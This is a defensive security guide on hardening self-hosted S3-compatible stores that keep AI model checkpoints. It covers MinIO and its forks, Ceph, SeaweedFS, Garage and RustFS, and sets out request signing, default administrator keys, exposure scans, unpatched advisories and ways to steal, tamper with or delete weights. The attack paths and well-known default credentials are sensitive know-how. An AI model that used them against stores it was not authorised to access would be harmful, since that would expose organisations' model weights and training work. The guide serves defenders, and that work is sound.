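# Securing self-hosted S3-compatible object stores that hold model checkpoints: known flaws, attacks and checks

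## How a self-hosted object store works and what access to it gives an attacker

An object store is software that keeps whole files (objects) in named containers (buckets) and serves them over HTTP. The best-known one is Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3). Because so many programs can use S3, other developers copied its interface, and software that accepts some or all of the same requests is called S3-compatible. Organisations that train AI models on their own hardware often run such software on their own machines to store checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, usually with the optimizer state needed to resume training.

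Object stores suit checkpoints. A large training job runs on many machines, any of which may fail, so the job regularly saves its state to storage that all of them can reach. It writes each file once and never edits it, which fits an object store because stored objects can't be edited in place. A script that saves to Amazon can usually save to a local store once its address and keys are changed. Vendors promote their products for this kind of work. MinIO advertises its server for AI and analytics pipelines, and RustFS promoted its mid-2026 beta for data lakes and AI workloads. Some checkpoints end up behind an S3 interface without anyone moving them. Versity (2025) offers a gateway that turns an existing file system into an S3 server, so programs can reach the same files through either one. Durham's *Versitygw* explains how to do this with the file systems of high-performance computing clusters,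 where training jobs already write.

### The products

MinIO is an open-source storage server, licensed under the AGPL, with about 61,000 stars on GitHub. The company that develops it, also called MinIO, archived the public code on 25 April 2026 and now directs users to its commercial product, AIStor. A community fork, SILO, was still publishing releases in late October 2026.

Ceph is a general-purpose storage cluster, and its RADOS Gateway (RGW) answers S3 requests. According to SUSE's *Ceph Object Gateway*, RGW supports a large subset of Amazon's S3 interface. It also accepts requests in the style of Swift, OpenStack's object store.

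Users can access SeaweedFS through several interfaces, including S3, WebDAV and a mountable file system. It packs small files into large volumes, 30 GB by default. Software Heritage's *Using seaweedfs as object storage backend* lists the parts a deployment needs, including a master server (ideally three) and a "filer" with its own database, so a SeaweedFS store consists of several network services.

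Deuxfleurs, a small hosting provider, develops Garage. According to Deuxfleurs' *garage 2.4.1*, Garage serves small and medium clusters whose machines are in different places, and it keeps working when some of them go offline.

RustFS is the newcomer, whose team open-sourced the code in July 2025 and declared version 1.0.0 ready for production on 16 September 2026. *Announcing RustFS 1.0.0 GA* (Ma, 2026) claims more than 2.7 million deployed instances, by the vendor's own count.

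Unlike the other object stores, the Versity Gateway stores no data itself. It translates S3 requests into file system operations or passes them to another S3 store.

### Keys and permissions

A client identifies itself to an S3 store with two strings, an access key ID and a secret key. It sends the access key ID, which works like a user name, with each request. It uses the secret key only to sign requests and does not send it.

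Policies then determine what a user may do. They are JSON documents that allow or deny particular actions on particular buckets and objects. Administrators attach most policies to users or groups, but a bucket policy is attached to a bucket and specifies who may do what with it. MinIO's *Identity and Access Management* describes AIStor's rules, which follow Amazon's. A user without a policy can do nothing, and a rule that denies an action overrides one that allows it. A user can also create extra access keys for applications. Each key inherits the user's permissions, and a further policy can narrow them, so a training job can have a key that reaches only one bucket. Stores differ in how much of Amazon's policy language they support.

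The root credential is the administrator's key pair, set when the store starts, and access policies do not restrict it. MinIO advises against giving it to ordinary client programs in any environment. This advice is easy to ignore because the credential is available as soon as the store starts and never produces a permission error. But if a training script contains it, anyone who can read the script has full access to the store.

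A Security Token Service (STS) issues temporary keys to clients that present another login, such as one from a company's single sign-on system. It also issues a session token, which the client must send with each request.

A request may also carry no signature. RGW then assumes an anonymous user, according to Ceph's *Authentication and ACLs*, and the bucket's permissions determine what that user can do. If someone mistakenly sets a checkpoint bucket to "public", an attacker doesn't need a key to get the access that setting grants.

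### One signed upload, step by step

Amazon's Signature Version 4 (SigV4) lets a client prove that it holds the secret key without sending it. AWS's *Signature Calculations for the Authorization Header* shows the steps for uploading a tiny text file, `test$file.text`, to the bucket `examplebucket` on 24 May 2013. Uploading a piece of a checkpoint involves the same steps.

The client begins by writing the request down in a fixed form, the canonical request, so that both sides hash exactly the same bytes. It has six parts:

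| Part | In AWS's example |
|---|---|
| HTTP method | `PUT` |
| Path | `/test%24file.text` |
| Query string | empty |
| Headers and their values | date, host, body hash, timestamp, storage class |
| Names of those headers | `date;host;x-amz-content-sha256;x-amz-date;x-amz-storage-class` |
| SHA-256 hash of the body | `44ce7dd6…b072` |

The rules for this form are strict because a single different byte changes the hash. The client must encode a space as `%20`, never `+`, sort query parameters by name after encoding them, and preserve any double slash in an object's name. AWS warns that URL-encoding functions in standard libraries may get the encoding wrong and recommends writing a custom one.

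The string to sign comes next and has four lines: the algorithm name, the timestamp, the scope, and the SHA-256 hash of the canonical request. The scope, here `20130524/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request`, ties the signature to one date, one region and one service.

The client signs requests with a key derived from the secret key through a chain of HMACs. An HMAC is a keyed hash that only someone with the key can feasibly compute.

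```
k1          = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, "20130524")
k2          = HMAC(k1, "us-east-1")
k3          = HMAC(k2, "s3")
signing key = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature   = HMAC(signing key, string to sign)
```

In the example, the signature is `98ad7217…08bd`. The client puts it in the request's Authorization header, together with the access key ID, the scope and the list of signed headers. The chain lets an organisation give a machine only the signing key, which works for at most seven days and only for that region and service, and keep the secret key somewhere safer.

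When a request arrives, the server looks up the secret key for the access key ID, rebuilds the canonical request from what it received, runs the same chain to compute a signature, and compares the result with the signature sent. If they differ, AWS rejects the request.

All of the protection depends on that comparison, which the developers of each S3-compatible product had to write themselves, and some have got it wrong. A SigV4 server must also store each user's secret key, or something from which it can compute the signing key, whereas a website can store just a one-way hash of a password. An intruder who gains control of the server process can therefore expect to find every user's secret in usable form.

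The signature always covers the method, the path and the query string. It also covers the headers that the client lists, which must include the host and all of Amazon's own `x-amz-` headers except the one with the body hash, whose value enters the calculation anyway. Most other headers are optional, but AWS recommends signing them all.

Signing the body is also optional. A client can send the literal text `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` in place of the body's hash, and the signature is then valid for any body. Someone who can alter the traffic could therefore swap the checkpoint during an upload. Amazon limits the damage by accepting a signed request only within 15 minutes of its timestamp, and it recommends using HTTPS and signing both headers and bodies.

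HTTPS matters more here than the SigV4 signature. SigV4 doesn't encrypt anything, so anyone listening on a plain HTTP connection can copy the weights in transit. It also doesn't sign the server's replies, so a training node that downloads a checkpoint over plain HTTP can't use SigV4 to verify that the bytes came from the store.

### Presigned URLs

A presigned URL is a link that contains its own signature. Until the link expires, anyone who has it can make one kind of request, such as downloading a particular object, without a key. Teams use these links to share a file with a colleague or send it to a browser.

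A presigned link's signature is calculated in nearly the same way as the upload's, and AWS's *Authenticating Requests* describes the differences. The authentication data goes in the link's query string instead of a header. The link also includes a lifetime, which can be from one second to seven days (604,800 seconds). The canonical request includes that lifetime, so the holder cannot extend it. The body is not signed, because the person who makes the link does not know what someone else will upload with it. A presigned upload link to `step-9000.ckpt` therefore lets its holder store anything under that name.

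A presigned URL allows only what its signer is allowed to do, and the store checks the signer's permissions when someone uses the URL, as AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs* explains. Removing the signer's permission therefore disables URLs already in circulation. A URL signed with temporary credentials stops working when those credentials become invalid, even if its own expiry time is later. Policies don't restrict the root credential, so an administrator can cancel a URL signed with it only by changing that credential, which is another reason to keep it out of scripts.

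AWS also points out that people are more likely to treat query strings as metadata than they are headers. Web servers and proxies commonly log query strings, and anyone who can read a log line containing a link can use that link until it expires.

### Reading, writing and deleting checkpoints

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each. A full checkpoint is much larger because training commonly also keeps a more precise "master" copy of each weight, at 4 bytes, and the widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages per weight (its moments), at 4 bytes each. The total is 14 bytes per parameter, or about 980 GB.

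A thief who only wants to use the model needs the 140 GB of weights, but not the master copy or the moments. At a full 10 Gbit/s, or 1.25 GB per second, copying the weights takes about 112 seconds and copying the whole checkpoint takes about 13 minutes. Real transfers run slower than the line rate, and over a 1 Gbit/s internet link the weights take about 19 minutes. Even then, somebody will probably read an emailed alert too late to stop the theft. The thief needs only read permission, which administrators grant more freely than any other because evaluation jobs, inference servers and colleagues all need it.

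Write access is in some ways worse than theft, which leaves the original intact. An attacker who can replace a checkpoint can change the model's behaviour, and the next job that resumes from that file or serves it will use the altered weights. The request signature and body hash don't prevent this, because the attacker signs the upload with a valid key and the store has no way to check whether the weights are the right ones.

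An attacker who replaces a checkpoint can also run code on the machine that loads it. Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save PyTorch models, can contain instructions to call arbitrary functions, and a program that loads such a file without restrictions runs them. The attacker's code then runs inside the compute cluster, on a training node, with whatever keys and network access the job has. Formats that hold only numbers and a description of their layout, such as safetensors, prevent this, but they don't stop an attacker from altering the weights.

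An attacker who deletes checkpoints can destroy training progress. If they delete only the newest checkpoint, the job falls back to the one before. If they delete all of them while a job is running, the next crash sends the job back to the beginning. A run that has occupied 1,000 GPUs for ten days would lose 240,000 GPU-hours of work. Deleting is also much faster than stealing, because a delete request is tiny whatever the object's size.

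An attacker may be able to delete data without having permission to delete objects. On a bucket that keeps no old versions, uploading a new object under an existing name destroys the previous one, so write access is enough. Permission to change a bucket's settings can also be enough. MinIO can expire objects automatically under lifecycle rules, as MinIO's *Core Settings* mentions, and an attacker who can edit those rules can make the server delete objects.

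### Where an attacker can enter

Training jobs use the S3 interface, which is also an attacker's obvious way in. To get in through it, an attacker needs a working key or presigned URL, a bucket open to anonymous users, or a flaw in the server's checks. An ordinary user's key gives the attacker only the access that the policies allow that user.

Administrators use the administration interface to create users and change permissions. In RGW it is under the path `/admin`, and Red Hat's *Developer Guide* says that it also manages data, quotas and usage, and that clients sign requests to it in the same way as S3 requests. An intruder with access to this interface can create a new user, whose keys will keep working after the organisation replaces the stolen ones. Closing the web console's port may not keep intruders out of the interface. MinIO's console can run on its own port, usually 9001, but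 in MinIO's instructions the command-line tool sends administrative commands to port 9000, which is also used for uploads and downloads.

Behind both interfaces, the servers in a cluster also send requests to each other, known as internode traffic. Each server must let its peers read and write stored data, so a machine that can impersonate a peer may bypass the policies entirely. Object stores differ in how their servers authenticate each other. In RustFS, operators can set a separate secret for internode traffic, and RustFS's *Credential Management* recommends doing so where node authentication should not depend on the root credential. Without that secret, a leaked root credential also endangers internode traffic.

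Finally, an attacker may have access to the host, the machine on which the store runs. Anyone who can log in there with enough privileges does not need to send the store any requests. The root credential is often in an environment variable or a file. MinIO's *Settings and Configurations* shows that AIStor can read it at startup from a path such as `/run/secrets/root_user`. When the Versity Gateway runs on a file system, each checkpoint is an ordinary file that anyone with the right file permissions can copy, replace or delete. Durham's guide sets the gateway's root key pair in the command that starts it and gives a login node, a machine that a cluster's users share, as an example of where to run it. The guide adds that users will probably need technical support to find an open port, and that the support staff will then be curious about security.

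## Finding out which store is running, who can reach it and whether it still gets fixes

The main store at a large site is easy to find. Sandia National Laboratories has about 30 PB of S3 storage, split between Albuquerque and Livermore, and puts generative AI models in it, according to *Experience Deploying Containerized GenAI Services at an HPC Center* (2025). Stores that came with another program are easier to overlook, and staff might not know they have one. *A Big Data Architecture for Early Identification and Categorization of Dark Web* (2024) describes a machine-learning system in which MinIO runs among 66 Kubernetes pods (small groups of containers) and keeps the models in a bucket called `models`. Pigsty, a PostgreSQL distribution, offers MinIO as a module, and many of its users keep database backups there. In November 2025 users of Rockstor, a storage product, noticed that the MinIO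 image it relied on no longer received updates, and Hooverdan (2025) opened an issue to track the problem.

### Listing the stores

It is therefore better to search the machines than to ask around, by listing the running processes and container images on every host and in every Kubernetes cluster, including test machines and researchers' workstations. The program names to look for are `minio`, `silo`, `radosgw` (Ceph), `weed` (SeaweedFS), `garage`, `rustfs` and `versitygw`. A search for "minio" alone can miss the SILO fork, whose service is called `silo`. But SILO's edition of MinIO's settings guide shows that the fork kept the `MINIO_` prefix for its environment variables and still reads `/etc/default/minio`, so a search for those finds both MinIO and SILO.

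For each store, write down the product, the exact release, who built it, and whether it runs on one server or several.

MinIO, AIStor and SILO use the same format for release names, so the name does not show which product is running. `RELEASE.2025-10-15T17-29-55Z` is the last open-source MinIO, `RELEASE.2026-04-11T03-20-12Z` is AIStor, and `RELEASE.2026-10-26T00-00-00Z` is SILO. The release name is best read from the running server (`mc admin info` prints it for MinIO), because installation files can lag behind. When SILO published its October 2026 release, its Helm chart (a package of Kubernetes settings) still installed the September one by default.

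MinIO is written in Go, which compiles libraries into the program, so copies from different builders can contain different library flaws even when the MinIO source is the same. Running `go version -m` on the program file prints the Go version and libraries it was built with.

The number of servers a store runs on affects which flaws apply to it and what can replace it. MinIO's 2023 credential leak, for example, affected only distributed deployments, and the free edition of AIStor runs only on a single server.

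### Testing who can reach them

Firewall rules show what someone intended, so an administrator checking who can reach a store needs to test the connections. The test tries every port on each storage host from a training node, an office computer, the VPN and a machine outside the organisation. Testing only the familiar ports could miss MinIO's web console, which uses a random port unless the administrator chooses one. MinIO servers also send traffic to each other on the S3 port, normally 9000, so a client that can reach the S3 API can also reach the internode interface. Ceph's storage daemons listen on separate ports, which a training job that uses only S3 doesn't need to reach.

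Test deployments deserve extra scrutiny. MinIO's instructions for trying the server in Docker publish ports 9000 and 9001. Docker opens these ports on all of the machine's network interfaces by default, and the server starts with a well-known administrator password. *InferD* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI serving software, whose developers assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one.

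A policy that admits only certain IP addresses does not replace a firewall. Proxies use the `X-Forwarded-For` header to report a client's address, but by default MinIO accepts this header from anyone who connects. A client that can reach the port directly can therefore fake its address. SILO has a setting that lists trusted proxies, but it is off by default.

The test is worth repeating after network changes. At Sandia, a simple routing change made to speed up access from one cluster raised its bandwidth to the S3 store by an order of magnitude. Changes like that can also let new machines reach the store.

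### How many are on the open internet

Bitsight, a security-ratings company, continuously scans the whole internet and publishes counts by country. Copies of its pages from 2026 suggest that roughly 40,000 MinIO services are reachable. *MinIO Products Global Footprint* lists 20,063 in China, or 46.81% of the total, which implies a total of about 42,900. The same calculation gives about 37,600 consoles from *MinIO Console Global Footprint* and about 44,100 from another version of that page, *MinIO Console unspecified Global Footprint*. These figures overlap, so adding them together would count some services more than once.

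In January 2025, Bitsight's *All Global Observations Footprint* listed 34,989 MinIO observations. If Bitsight counted the same thing both times, the number rose about 22% during a period when MinIO stopped fixing its free server.

An older, larger figure that still circulates comes from the security firm Security Joes, which reported 52,125 exposed MinIO instances in September 2023, according to HKCERT's *Hackers exploit MinIO storage system to breach corporate networks*. Paganini, who covered the report at the time, wrote that the researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Bitsight used a different scanner with different rules, so its lower figures don't show that exposure fell.

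None of these figures shows how many servers are vulnerable. Security Joes confirmed that about 38% of the instances it found ran a safe version, but the rest are unconfirmed. Scanners often rely on the version a server reports, but LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) explains that a patched server may report an old version and a vulnerable one may have a custom banner that hides its version. The counts also provide little information about AI developers. About 83% of the observations with a known industry belong to technology companies, but Bitsight warns that hosting providers inflate such categories because they own the addresses their customers use.

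No comparable count of RGW servers appears to be public. The number of self-hosted buckets that anyone can read without a key is also unknown. The nearest figure is for cloud platforms. Paganini (2026) reports in *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet. No Password Required* that Mysterium VPN found 535,480 buckets with public file listings on Amazon, Google, Azure, DigitalOcean and Alibaba.

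### How attackers find a store

Finding an open bucket on Amazon mostly means guessing its name, since Amazon publishes no list of bucket names. There are around 10^101 possible names. To see how strangers find open buckets, Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues (2023), in *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, put 112 decoy buckets on Amazon in February 2022 and left them open for six months. They named 48 after organisations such as Tesla, Stanford and the FBI. Another 40 had random 16-character names, and the researchers leaked half of those names in places such as GitHub and Pastebin.

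*Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (APNIC, 2024), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that the first scan of the decoy buckets came 40 minutes after deployment. Buckets named after companies attracted the most traffic. Visitors found buckets by guessing their exact names rather than following the leaked links. Of 6,567 IP addresses, more than 700 tried to download a file and more than 100 uploaded one.

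Most visitors only checked whether a bucket existed, and some were probably security companies. A second experiment gave clearer evidence of intent. The researchers left a document containing login details for a decoy server and a note telling the reader to add a three-digit token to the password. Eight actors tried the login, and three of them tried all 1,000 possible tokens, so they had evidently read and understood the document.

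A random bucket name on Amazon gives real protection against strangers. It protects a self-hosted store much less, because an attacker looks for the server's address instead. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and a scanner that tries a million per second can check one port on all of them in about 72 minutes. Once the attacker has found the server, they can reach its login page, administration interface and any flaws in its request checks, whatever the buckets are called. The bucket names are also likely to be easier to guess, because they don't have to differ from every other customer's, as they do on Amazon. The dark-web system, for example, uses `models` and `datasets`.

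These internet scans can't find a store that has only a private address, but an intruder on a training node could, and may have only a few thousand addresses to try.

### How open-source MinIO stopped getting fixes

MinIO moved its server from the permissive Apache licence to the AGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version, or lets others use one over a network, to share its source. The company began the change in October 2019 and completed it in May 2021. MinIO's *From Open Source to Free and Open Source* (2021) presents this as a step towards free software. The maintainer of SILO thinks the change was meant to give the company leverage in its later licence disputes with Nutanix and Weka. The company cannot withdraw the licence from code it has already published, so others are free to keep patching that code.

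In March 2025, MinIO co-founder Harshavardhana announced that the free edition would be "simplified" (Jander, 2025, *MinIO Faces Fallout for Stripping Functions from Open Source Version*). The change removed the web console's administrative functions, such as policies, monitoring and replication, and left little more than an object browser. This annoyed users and also created a security risk, since anyone who wanted to keep the old console had a reason to stop updating.

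MinIO stopped providing ready-made container images just as users needed a security fix. On 15 October 2025 it published what turned out to be its last open-source release, which fixed a flaw that let restricted keys exceed their limits. MinIO's *RELEASE.2025-10-15T17-29-55Z* (2025) advised all users to upgrade immediately and told those who ran containers to build the image themselves. In *MinIO stops distributing free Docker images*, a Hacker News discussion started by LexSiga, a commenter pointed out that the project's front page had already offered no timetable for releases before the company changed it to "source code only".

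MinIO put the project into "maintenance mode" on 3 December 2025, writing that it would accept no new features and might consider critical security fixes case by case. Linuxiac's *MinIO Ends Active Development, Steers Users Toward Paid AIStor* objected that users had no warning or transition period. The company archived the repository in February 2026 and, according to It's FOSS, again in April.

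MinIO had complained that outsiders contributed little to the code. A critic in the forum thread *GitHub - minio/minio* conceded this but disliked how the company had handled the change. Users mainly objected that MinIO had built its following on free software and was now sending them to a proprietary product for security fixes.

The archived project still contains advice that could mislead an administrator. Its front page recommends building from source to get the latest "security updates", although the project no longer receives any. SILO's maintainer found that the archived project's security policy also still promised that "we will always provide security updates for the latest release."

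### An advisory with no open-source fix

An advisory from April 2026 describes a flaw that lets someone who knows a valid access key ID upload objects without the secret key, so an attacker could use it to replace a checkpoint. OSV's *GHSA-9c4q-hq6p-c237* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists every open-source release since May 2023 as affected. It names a fixed release of AIStor, dated 11 April 2026, but no fixed version of the open-source module. The "last affected" version it gives for that module was built from a commit of 12 February 2026.

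The US government's database, NVD, is easier to misread. *CVE-2026-41145 Detail* lists the flaw in MinIO "prior to RELEASE.2026-04-11T03-20-12Z". An administrator could reasonably conclude that the free server should be upgraded to that release, but the release exists only as AIStor.

### Choosing what to run

Keeping checkpoints on the last open-source version of MinIO is hard to justify. A firewall limits who can exploit MinIO's flaws, but it must still let every training job through.

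**AIStor** is the direct replacement for MinIO, and the company that wrote MinIO patches it. The company released the April fix three days before the advisory. The free edition may suit a small store on one server, but a distributed store needs the Enterprise edition. SILO's maintainer, who offers a free competitor, says Enterprise costs around $100,000 a year for 400 TiB, which holds about 450 full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model.

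**SILO** released its own fix for the April flaw on 17 April, three days after the advisory. By late October it had fixed seven CVEs disclosed since MinIO's last open-source release, along with 18 weaknesses it found through its own reviews and tests. One of the 18 let a user with rights only over a bucket's objects change the bucket's settings. An old MinIO server can therefore have serious flaws that no CVE scanner will report.

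Scanners also make the opposite mistake, often flagging SILO for flaws it has already fixed. This happens because the fork kept MinIO's module name, and many advisories list no fixed version under that name. Administrators have to check each warning against SILO's security notes.

The larger concern is that SILO depends heavily on one person. For the April release, one AI coding agent drafted each patch and another attacked it. The maintainer read the changes, ran the tests and decided what to merge, but wrote none of the code. The fix for a password-guessing flaw needed three follow-up changes. But the maintainer uses the server in Pigsty, so has a reason to keep it working. Moving to SILO takes little work because it reads MinIO's existing drives. In a cluster, all the nodes should upgrade together, and rolling back one node at a time isn't supported.

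**Rebuilt packages**, which several companies compile from MinIO's source and sell or give away, may fix the libraries inside MinIO without fixing MinIO's own code. For the privilege flaw of October 2025, Chainguard's *CGA-vcgp-ggph-vrjr* lists a fix to the server itself, because MinIO had published one that Chainguard could package. An August 2026 record, OSV's *CGA-377p-pc48-wjx8* (2026), lists a fix only to Go's standard library. The package version in that record contains the date 17 July 2026, which is later than AIStor's April fix, but the record doesn't show that the package is safe from the April flaw.

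Docker's *MinIO End of Life* advertises paid support on the grounds that the original developer no longer patches new MinIO flaws. Before relying on any such package, it makes sense to ask the supplier which change to MinIO's own code fixes GHSA-9c4q-hq6p-c237, since a clean scan of the libraries doesn't show that this flaw is fixed.

**Ceph** is still an active project, though moving to it means copying the data and learning to run a different kind of cluster. On 19 August 2026, Ceph's *[CVE] [URGENT] Squid v19.2.6 and Tentacle v20.2.4 released* announced fixes for four serious flaws, including one in RGW's signature check and one in its temporary credentials. Openwall (2026) credits the signature flaw to two people at CLYSO, a company that works on Ceph, so people outside the core project do examine the code. Unlike MinIO, Ceph released the fixes as open source, and did so for two release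 lines.

Installing them caused problems for the hosting company ZeroServices, which upgraded the day after the release. Its own tools still worked, but about 5% of requests on one cluster began to fail, according to ZeroServices' *When a CVE Fix Breaks Your Clients*. Organisations that get Ceph from a distributor may also wait much longer for fixes. For an earlier RGW authentication bypass, Vulners' *CVE-2024-48916* lists distributors' notices dated from December 2024 to May 2026. This is another reason to record who built the software.

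**Younger servers** have shorter security records. The first RustFS version declared ready for production is less than three months old. According to Vulners, versions up to alpha.81 wrote secret keys and session tokens to their ordinary logs. It's FOSS recommends SeaweedFS as one of three open-source replacements for MinIO, but the recommendation is based on features and is little evidence of security.

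A short list of published flaws may only mean that few people have looked, so it isn't strong evidence that a server is safe. MinIO had been widely used for years, and GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Minio/Minio package* lists 15 advisories for it from 2020 to 2025. SILO's reviewers still found 18 more weaknesses within about a year. An organisation that picks a younger server should expect similar discoveries. Before moving any checkpoints, it should check that the project publishes advisories and says which releases it will patch.

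## Replacing default and shared administrator keys

If nobody has chosen an administrator password, MinIO still starts, using `minioadmin` as both the access key ID and the secret key of the root credential. Anyone who knows this and can connect to the store has full control of it. MinIO's *Startup Configuration File* lists the same default for both fields in AIStor, the company's commercial product.

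### What the other products do

RustFS does the same with `rustfsadmin`, which RustFS's *Environment Variables* describes as "for first-boot convenience only". To make migration easier, RustFS also accepts many of MinIO's environment variables, including those for the root user and password. An environment file copied from an old MinIO server can set both to `minioadmin` on a new RustFS server. An administrator who tests only `rustfsadmin` would miss this, although RustFS logs a warning about the outdated variable names.

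SeaweedFS has no default password, but until credentials are configured, it lets anyone perform any S3 operation with unsigned requests. SeaweedFS's *S3 Credentials* calls this "Allow-All Mode". The Docker image starts in this mode unless the operator supplies keys. Adding the first user turns authentication on permanently, even if an administrator later deletes every user.

A SeaweedFS server started with no configuration leaves its store open. The "secure, auto-generated keys" that SeaweedFS's *S3 Configuration Overview* advertises for such a server belong to the service that issues temporary credentials. SeaweedFS also has a separate web interface for administration, which has no login unless the operator sets `-adminPassword`. Visitors can create S3 users there, so they could give themselves a key even if the store's S3 port requires one.

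Garage has no built-in S3 key, and nobody can use a bucket through the S3 interface until an administrator creates a key and grants it access. Since version 2.3.0, Garage can also create a first key from environment variables. Garage's *Quick Start* fills these with random values from `openssl`, so people who paste its commands each get different secrets. Third-party packaging can still introduce a shared secret. For example, devenv, a tool for setting up development environments, gives Garage the fixed administration token `devtoken`, though by default only programs on the same machine can reach the administration interface.

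With MicroCeph, a packaged version of Ceph for Ubuntu, the administrator creates S3 users by hand. The command that creates a user generates random keys unless the administrator supplies them, but MicroCeph's *Get started* tutorial sets the access key ID to `foo` and the secret to `bar`. Another version of the tutorial generates a random pair and then adds `foo` and `bar`, and the output shows both pairs as active. An RGW user can have several working keys, so adding a strong key does not disable a weak one.

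### How example keys reach production

When people copy sample files, they also copy the sample keys. The sample Docker Compose file in SeaweedFS's documentation uses `s3admin` and `s3secret`, while its Docker command uses `admin` and `secret`. Apache Doris, a database project, also uses `admin` and `secret` in its instructions for connecting to SeaweedFS. SeaweedFS keys set through environment variables always have full administrator rights and cannot be limited to one bucket, so a training job that uses them has those rights too.

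Administrators may not know about a default key if the store came with another program. TU Wien's *Storage Service* describes a component for Kubernetes deployments that contains SeaweedFS. Its default configuration creates an administrator with `seaweedfsadmin` as both the ID and the secret.

Keys also spread inside container images. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) covers about 52,900 images. One scanner flagged 10,303 of them (about 19%) for a credential in an environment variable or file. A second scanner found apparent secrets in 76.9% of the images, but most of these were example keys, test data or already public material. An example key is harmless if no server accepts it, but servers do accept `minioadmin`, so a scanner that ignores well-known examples could overlook a working administrator password.

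Machine-learning tools have the same problem. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-77933* (October 2026) reported static credentials in the default Docker Compose file of DB-GPT, an open-source AI tool, in versions up to 0.8.2.

MLflow, a platform for tracking experiments and models, shipped with the administrator username `admin` and password `password1234`. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) announced a fix in February, but Gopinath (2026), in *The Password Was “password1234”. It Was Shipped That Way on Purpose*, reported finding the password in the source code in April. The maintainers replied that, to be exposed, an operator would have to enable password login and then skip the documented step of changing the password. They added a startup warning in version 3.12.0. This login is separate from the object store's keys, but MLflow can fetch and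 save model files for its users, so its administrator may be able to reach checkpoints without an S3 key.

Automatically generated keys can also be weak. In August, Red Hat (2026) recorded a flaw in its Data Science Pipelines Operator, which sets up machine-learning pipelines and the MinIO store behind them. If the user supplied no MinIO keys, the operator generated them with an ordinary random-number generator whose starting value was the current time in nanoseconds. The same starting value always produces the same keys, so someone who knew the second in which the operator ran would have a billion starting values to try, compared with about 10^77 possibilities for a truly random 32-byte secret.

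According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-18611*, an attacker who could reach the MinIO service could work out its keys without logging in, and so get all of the pipeline's stored files. The operator generates keys only when the user supplies none, so supplying random keys avoids the flaw.

### Why the access key ID matters too

AIStor's sample configuration sets the root user to `minioadmin` and the password to `secret-CHANGE-ME`. An administrator who follows it literally will change the password and keep the ID. Changing only the password is enough only if the server always checks signatures properly, and MinIO's two authentication flaws from April 2026 let an attacker upload objects with only a valid ID. Both NVD and GitLab's *CVE-2026-40344* (2026) give `minioadmin` as the obvious ID to try.

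Changing the ID to something random is therefore worthwhile as well. This doesn't replace a patch, because the ID is not secret, but it stops someone who knows nothing about the store from guessing a valid ID on the first attempt.

### How often default keys work, and how fast bots find leaked ones

The best recent count of example keys in use covers LiteLLM, a gateway that companies put between their applications and AI model providers. Its setup guide uses `sk-1234` as the administrator key. The security company Wiz scanned 3,074 internet-facing gateways in February 2026, and 294 (9.6%) accepted that key.

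The figure of 294 gateways combines two mistakes. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that 191 of them had no key set, so they would have accepted anything. The other 103, or 3.4% of all the gateways scanned, still had the example key. Running SeaweedFS without credentials resembles the first mistake, and leaving MinIO on `minioadmin` resembles the second.

A second scan in August found more than 85,000 LiteLLM instances, but most appeared to be decoys or test systems, so there is no current figure. Applying the February percentage to the roughly 40,000 MinIO services in Bitsight's counts would be a guess, because LiteLLM and MinIO have different installers and users.

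LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting an administrator key. Some default passwords will therefore never get a CVE. A scanner that only compares version numbers with CVE lists will miss them, so somebody has to try the passwords.

Leaked keys are a slightly different problem, because attackers have to find them first. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University tested how long this takes by publishing 300 container images over four months. Each was a copy of the nginx web server with decoy AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys. In *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*, Markovic (2026) reports that someone used one AWS key 7.86 seconds after publication. Among the first 100 images, all on Docker Hub, the median delay was 51 seconds, and every AWS key was used within 15 minutes.

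The bots almost never ran the images. They apparently read each image's build history to find the layers (the stacked sets of files that make up an image) likely to contain credentials, then downloaded and searched only those. Docker Hub's download counter lags by five or six minutes, so an owner who waits for the first recorded download before deleting an image is probably too late.

These times don't transfer directly to a private object store. An AWS key works from anywhere, and bots can try it at AWS's public endpoints, whereas a key to a store on a private network is useless without a route to that network. But an image that contains the key often contains the store's address too, and an intruder who gets into the network months later can use both if the key still works. Old keys often still work. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Truffle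 Security found more than 9,000 publicly accessible AWS key pairs that were still active.

### Moving training jobs off the root credential

If training jobs share the root credential, replacing it straight away will make their next checkpoint save fail. Moving the jobs to new credentials first is safer. If request logging is on, administrators can use the access key IDs in the logs to find machines that still use the old key.

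Each job, or at least each team, should have its own user, so that an administrator can revoke one key without stopping everyone else's work. The commands below create a user called `trainer`. In SeaweedFS and Garage, they also give that user access to an existing bucket called `checkpoints`.

```
# SeaweedFS, inside "weed shell"
s3.user.provision -name trainer -bucket checkpoints -role readwrite

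# Garage
garage key create trainer
garage bucket allow --read --write checkpoints --key trainer

# Ceph RGW
radosgw-admin user create --uid=trainer --display-name=trainer
```

The SeaweedFS command can give an evaluation job the `readonly` role instead. The example key in Garage's guide also has `--owner` permission, which a job that only reads and writes checkpoints doesn't need. The Ceph command omits the keys so that RGW generates them.

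### Replacing the root credential

The command `openssl rand -hex 32` generates a 64-character secret from 32 random bytes. If a product accepts no more than 40 characters, the length of Amazon's secret keys, `openssl rand -hex 20` produces a secret that is still far too long to guess. The root user's ID should be random too.

The new access key and secret key should not go into a Dockerfile or a Git repository, because they stay readable in earlier image layers or commits even after someone deletes them. A file that the container system mounts when the server starts is a better place. RustFS reads such files through `RUSTFS_ACCESS_KEY_FILE` and `RUSTFS_SECRET_KEY_FILE`. Command-line arguments are a poor choice on a shared machine, because other users can normally see them in the process list.

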